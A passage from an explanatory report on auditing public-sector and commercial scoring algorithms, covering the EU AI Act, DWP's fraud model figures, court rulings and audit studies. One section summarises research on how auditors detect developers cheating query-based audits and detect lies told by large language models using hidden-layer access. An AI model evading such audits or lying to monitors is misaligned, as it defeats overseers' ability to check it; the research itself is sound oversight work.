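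| Register the system in an EU database (Article 49) | Provider, and deployers that are public authorities | No |

A check of the training data should have revealed that Rotterdam's data included too few young people, but it would not have shown that being a woman raised a person's score. Finding that required changing the input and running the model again. The Act requires testing but does not specify which traits to test or how large a gap is too large. Amsterdam tested its model more carefully than most cities would, but did not test how it treated parents.

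The logging duty is similarly open-ended. Article 12 specifies what a log must contain for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. For a benefits or credit score, it requires only a record of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system. If a provider logs only the time and the score, nobody can use the log to run a substitution test.

Providers of benefits, credit, police and court systems check their own compliance before the systems go into use, and only some biometric systems need an independent assessor. Later, a national market surveillance authority can demand a provider's documents and training data. An equality body can obtain documents through that authority and, if the documents aren't enough to establish whether somebody's rights were infringed, ask the authority to have the system tested. Such testing is the step in the Act most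 likely to expose a learned criterion, but it depends on somebody already suspecting one.

### Exemptions and dates

A provider can declare that a system on the list is not high-risk, for example if it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares a file for a human decision. Systems that profile people don't qualify for this exemption, which rules out models that score individuals. Providers that use the exemption must document their reasoning and register the system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, removes the summary of that reasoning from the register, although authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

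Annex III's entry on credit excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so it would not cover the payment-fraud models at Visa and Ant. The entry on benefits has no such exception. A city could still argue that a model like Rotterdam's only selected people for investigation and did not evaluate anyone's eligibility. That argument seems weak when the investigation can end in a loss of benefit, but the wording allows it. A scorecard whose rules people wrote entirely by hand is outside the Act because it does not meet the Act's definition of an AI system.

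The same regulation postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III uses to 2 December 2027. According to the Official Journal, the regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and was published on 24 July. Other accounts give other dates because Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council adopted its decision on 29 June. The postponement doesn't mention the part of the Act that contains the register, but there is little to register until the rules that define high-risk systems apply.

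Lawmakers cited late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities as main reasons for the delay. The standards matter more than usual here because the law presumes that a provider complies if it follows a harmonised standard, and because a standard could turn a phrase such as "possible biases" into a specific test. The Commission is supposed to have standards and guidance ready in time, but the new date is fixed even if they are late.

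The duties will apply to systems already in use on that date only if their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A bank that launches a credit score in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting the new requirements. It is unclear whether retraining on fresh data would count as a change of design. This matters because retraining can replace every criterion a model uses while leaving its design as it was.

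### Data for testing bias

Tests for ethnic bias need data on some people's ethnic origin, the use of which European data protection law heavily restricts. The European Union added Article 4a to the Act in July 2026, and it has already taken effect. It lets providers and deployers use such data to detect and correct bias where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The earlier version covered only providers of high-risk systems. With this data, a bank could fit a linear probe for ethnic origin or calculate conditional Shapley values.

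Two of the conditions make checking harder. Other parties are not allowed to access the sensitive data, so an outside auditor would probably have to send code to the bank and get totals back, as reporters did with Amsterdam. The bank must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias. In Amsterdam's pilot, the corrected model turned out to be biased the other way, and a city that had deleted the data after the correction would have had to collect it again to discover this. The article doesn't require deployers, or providers of systems that aren't high-risk, to look for bias.

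### Predicting crime from a profile

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the Act has banned outright the use of AI systems to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. Predictions based on more than profiling are allowed but count as high-risk.

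The two are hard to tell apart in a learned rule. The first line of the Broward County rule list predicts an arrest for any man aged 18 to 20, and a European police force that acted on that line alone would probably break the ban. The third line relies on the number of prior offences, which are verifiable facts, though about earlier crimes. Anyone can see which line of a list produced a prediction. The law rarely makes an organisation find out what its model learned, but a force using a model made of 500 trees would have to establish how far each prediction depended on age and neighbourhood before it could say whether the prediction was legal.

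### American rules

In the United States, the duties depend on who runs the system. Federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies had a year to start testing these systems before use, assessing their impact, monitoring them, training their operators and giving people a way to appeal. An agency that can't comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum does not bind the states, which run unemployment insurance and much of the welfare system, so it would not have covered Michigan's fraud detector.

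State laws vary widely, and Idaho's 2019 law on pretrial risk scores does the most to expose a tool's criteria. It opens the data and records behind a score to public inspection and testing, lets defendants review how their own score was calculated, and stops the tool's owner from withholding this information as a trade secret. Eric Loomis had none of these rights in Wisconsin. A law Connecticut passed in 2023 requires its agencies to list their AI systems and assess whether they would lead to unlawful discrimination or unequal effects. A narrower Texas law, which took effect in January 2026, bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Under it, unequal effects alone don't prove intent, so the ban wouldn't normally cover a criterion that nobody chose.

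The best evidence on how compulsory audits work in practice comes from hiring. Since July 2023 New York City has required annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. Wright and colleagues (2024), cited in Galdón-Clavell's *Applied and Filtered* (2026), found that only 5% of the employers covered had posted an audit, and that 96% of the published audits reported passing ratios. An employer with a bad result has an obvious reason not to publish it, so the 96% is weak evidence about the other employers, although nearly all the tools may be fair. The audit also covers only the tool, not the rest of the hiring process.

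### Britain's benefits department

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its public bodies work under general law, above all the Equality Act 2010, which requires them to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. In *Bridges* (2020), a case about face recognition, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty because they had never tried to find out whether their software made more mistakes about women or ethnic minorities. The manufacturer's commercial secrecy did not excuse the police, because they could not delegate the duty.

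The duty leaves public bodies free to decide how to check, and DWP's check on its advances model had large gaps. DWP tests a trait only if at least 70% of claimants have answered the relevant equality question. Too few of the people the model flagged had answered, so age was the only legally protected trait in the published analysis. *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) quotes Amnesty International's evidence to Parliament that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". That claim is too strong, because the department could survey a sample of flagged claimants or run substitution tests, neither of which needs a complete set of answers. It had also tested more traits in an internal analysis from February 2024, which found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP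 ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

The published figures compare each group with a reference group. For age, the reference is claimants aged 35 to 44.

| Group | How often the model flagged them | How often staff refused a flagged request |
|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals, compared with UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Aged 16–24 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
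| Aged 55–65 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Couples, compared with single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness, compared with others | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model flagged people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as the reference group, and those flags were much less likely to lead to a refusal. For people over 65 the ratio was 49, but they made up only 0.1% of the data. DWP accepted that the model was not working as well as expected for the older groups. It counted the result for couples as good because both figures are below 1. That standard is far too generous, because a flag on a couple was only about a quarter as likely to lead to a refusal as a flag on a single claimant. The model flagged couples 83% as often as single claimants, but multiplying the two figures shows that couples had only a fifth as many flagged-and-refused requests, relative to their numbers.

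The department also sends staff a random sample of requests, including some that the model rated as low risk. This is good practice, and something that auditors of Rotterdam's model could not reconstruct. It lets DWP estimate how much fraud the model misses, and it is the source of the claim that the model finds fraud 2.9 times as well as random selection. (One sentence in the assessment seems to say that half the sample consists of high-risk requests. That can't be right, because the ratio could then never exceed 2.)

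The savings have been small. According to Trendall, the department's most senior official told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 requests that staff refused. That is roughly £700 a request. The department would not say whether the savings exceed what it has spent on the model.

Departments must also publish a record of each algorithmic tool, but this requirement comes from guidance, not an Act of Parliament. DWP withholds 17 fields from its record for the advances model, citing an exemption for information that could hamper crime prevention. One of these fields covers whether the training data was complete and representative. It is hard to see how a general answer would help a fraudster. Someone refused information under freedom-of-information law can complain to a regulator, but nobody can bring such a complaint about the record.

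### An answer and a test

In October 2026 an MP asked the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what share had been upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The department replied on 22 October that it does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). Four weeks later, International Business Times UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing an AI model that picks out Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions.

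Both statements can be true. A review is not a fraud investigation, and in the advances process an employee checks what the model flags before anything is refused. But in the same reply, the department listed the extension of these reviews, called Targeted Case Reviews, among its measures against fraud. It had also already published some of what the MP wanted, including the relative rates by age. The department avoided the question by using the word "directly". Parliament can't check the use of these models well if a claim that a model picked out for review doesn't count as one that a model referred.

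A watchdog with better access reached a conclusion that its evidence doesn't fully support. The monitor of EU citizens' rights closed its inquiry with no further action in August 2026, according to IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). It had been assured that nationality is not a risk factor in the model, and concluded from this that EU citizens face no increased risk of disadvantage. But the assurance covers only the model's inputs, and the department's own figures show that its effects are unequal for non-UK nationals. EU citizens may differ from other foreign nationals, but the published analysis doesn't separate them. The disadvantage may also be slight, since flagged requests that staff then approve are typically delayed by one day.

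The next models may also produce disparities. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, cites internal documents that show disparities in several pilot tools as well as in the advances model.

### Two courts on automated welfare checks

Courts have been more willing to reject a system because it was impossible to check than to decide what it had learned. The Hague court relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, when it ruled against the secrecy of SyRI. The Dutch state had argued that publishing the risk model would let people adapt their behaviour to it. The court noted a risk that the system would link people to fraud because of low income or a migrant background, particularly since the authorities had used it in poorer neighbourhoods, and held that the law had too few safeguards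 to rule this out. It did not find that SyRI discriminated. The state did not appeal.

Britain is a party to the same convention, so a claimant there could make a similar argument about the fields DWP has withheld. But SyRI could combine records from many public bodies, which is a greater intrusion than scoring the details of a single claim, and a Dutch judgment doesn't bind a British court.

The South African case concerned rules written by people. The Social Relief of Distress grant paid R370 a month to people with almost no income. The agency automatically checked applicants against government databases and their bank accounts, and refused anyone whose monthly income was above R624. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria declared several of the grant's rules unlawful and unconstitutional. It objected to a process that accepted only online applications, a definition of income so broad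 that it could include irregular help from relatives, and an appeal that barred new evidence. The government sought leave to appeal, which normally suspends such an order.

People could see what was wrong with the grant without inspecting a model, because the threshold and the definition were in the regulations. With a learned score, applicants would have known that the system refused them but not what had counted against them. The point about appeals also applies to learned scores, since a right to appeal is of little use to someone who can't correct the facts that the software relied on.

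### What an auditor can find out

Each kind of access answers a different question, and more of one kind doesn't always make up for the lack of another.

| What the auditor has | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Which inputs the owner says the model uses | Whether the model behaves as described |
| Answers to queries | How the score moves when an input changes | Whether the owner gives the model's real answers |
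| The model file | The same, without relying on the owner, and what the model represents internally | Whether its criteria match real differences between people |
| Training data | Missing groups, skewed labels and realistic test cases | How the model treated people once in use |
| Outcomes | Error rates for each group | Mistakes about people whom nobody checked |

Rotterdam's reporters had the model file and some training data but no outcomes. Amsterdam's city council had everything in the table.

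Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how such resources trade off against each other. Their first task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups,

$$\Delta=\left|\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid A=1]-\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid A=0]\right|$$

where $f(x)$ is the prediction for person $x$ and $A$ marks the group. They trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, and added a term to the training loss that rewarded a large gap in some and penalised it in others, which gave them a wide range of gaps with known answers. Then they trained a second network to act as the auditor. It saw between 4 and 100 queries to a classifier, with the classifier's responses, and had to estimate the gap.

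The researchers varied the number of queries, the size of the auditor's network, and how much of the classifier that network had access to. At the lowest level of access, it received only the predictions. Higher levels added the raw score and then the hidden layers, one at a time from the output inwards. Different combinations could give the same error, so an auditor with limited access can sometimes compensate with more queries. Queries and computing power mattered more than access for estimating the gap.

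An auditor comparing two separate random groups needs about 2,700 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between Rotterdam's all-women and all-men copies (11.3% and 9.0%), at the usual 5% significance level. Access to the model's internal layers would not reduce that number much, because the uncertainty comes from which people happen to be in the sample.

In the second task, a developer sometimes reported the classifier's response to a different input, and the auditor had to detect the swap. Here, by contrast, access was decisive, and the early hidden layers helped most. A lender could cheat a query-based audit in the same way, by replacing an applicant's details with more favourable ones before scoring them. An auditor that holds the model file avoids this problem, provided the file is the model the lender actually uses. In the third task, detecting lies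 by four large language models, access to one hidden layer gave most of the benefit. Access to further layers did not always help with kinds of lie that the auditor had not trained on.

Goyal and colleagues used tiny classifiers with five inputs for the first two tasks, so we can't infer from their results how many queries a model with 315 inputs needs. Their estimates are also a lower limit on what an auditor could achieve, since a better method might get more from the same resources. Finding a gap between groups is also different from finding a criterion. To find a criterion through queries, an auditor has to choose which inputs to change, and more queries don't help if the auditor never changes the right one.

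### An employment agency that could not see its own software

Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, could not audit the software it used because it had too little access to it. Galdón-Clavell examined how the agency chooses candidates for employers. Staff turn a vacancy into filters and keywords, search a commercial platform called TalentClue, read the profiles it returns and send a shortlist to the employer. The study's data covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from September 2017 to September 2022.

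Men and women did about equally well overall, but not within every group. The audit divides each group's selection rate by that of the most successful group and treats a ratio below 0.80 as a warning, following American employment guidance. For jobs with mid-range salaries, women's shortlisting rate was 0.786 times men's. For women aged 46 to 55, the ratio was 0.77. Both ratios are just below the threshold, and an audit that splits the data by salary, sector, age and contract will find some low ratios by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the salary result, however, because the statistical evidence for it is strong. Non-binary candidates had a ratio of 0.295, based on only 285 records.

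People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, but the pipeline contained no candidates in that age group. A model that gave some weight to age would have let a few through, so their complete absence looks more like the result of a fixed filter or a cut in the data.

The audit can't show whether the platform caused any of these gaps. TalentClue's owner withheld its matching method, the weight of each signal and its own fairness tests from both the agency and the auditor. It isn't clear whether the platform has a learned criterion, because the search may simply match words. The agency kept no record of which profiles a search left out, which keywords staff chose or why they rejected people. Nearly a quarter of the records lacked the candidate's gender. A substitution test would have been possible if the agency had been able to submit altered profiles, but the audit used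 only past records.

The AI Act, which also treats recruitment as high-risk, would make some of this the vendor's duty. The vendor would have to tell the agency how accurate the system is and give it the information needed to interpret the results. The agency would remain responsible for its staff's keywords. The audit also found that the gap between men and women in shortlisting had shrunk from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit in only one of those years would have given the wrong impression of the other.

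### Whether human reviewers catch mistakes

Nearly all these systems rely on a person to correct the model. The evidence on whether people can do this is mixed, and how well they do it depends heavily on what they see.

DWP's figures are mildly encouraging. Staff were much less likely to refuse flagged requests from people aged 55 to 65 and from couples than from other groups, which suggests that they corrected many of the model's weaker flags rather than refusing whatever reached them. Staff also don't know whether a request came from the model, so they can't defer to it. But the figures can't show whether the refusals were right.

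A technical fault at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a better test by giving staff wrong risk scores for some calls. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later worked out the correct scores and found that staff were less likely to follow the model's recommendation when the score they saw was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Staff had other information about the family, which probably explains how they noticed the errors.

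Reviewers do worse when they have little independent information. Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded in 2022 that people are mostly unable to do what such policies expect of them, and that the policies can make a faulty system look legitimate. Consistent with this, the expert analysts mostly adopted whichever outcome measure their AI agent favoured.

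Reviewers can catch a wrong score more easily than a bad criterion. A reviewer in Allegheny County could notice that a high score didn't fit a particular family. In Rotterdam, about a fifth of the flags in the all-women copy of the data were due to sex, but a reviewer couldn't tell from a flagged woman's file whether hers was one of them.
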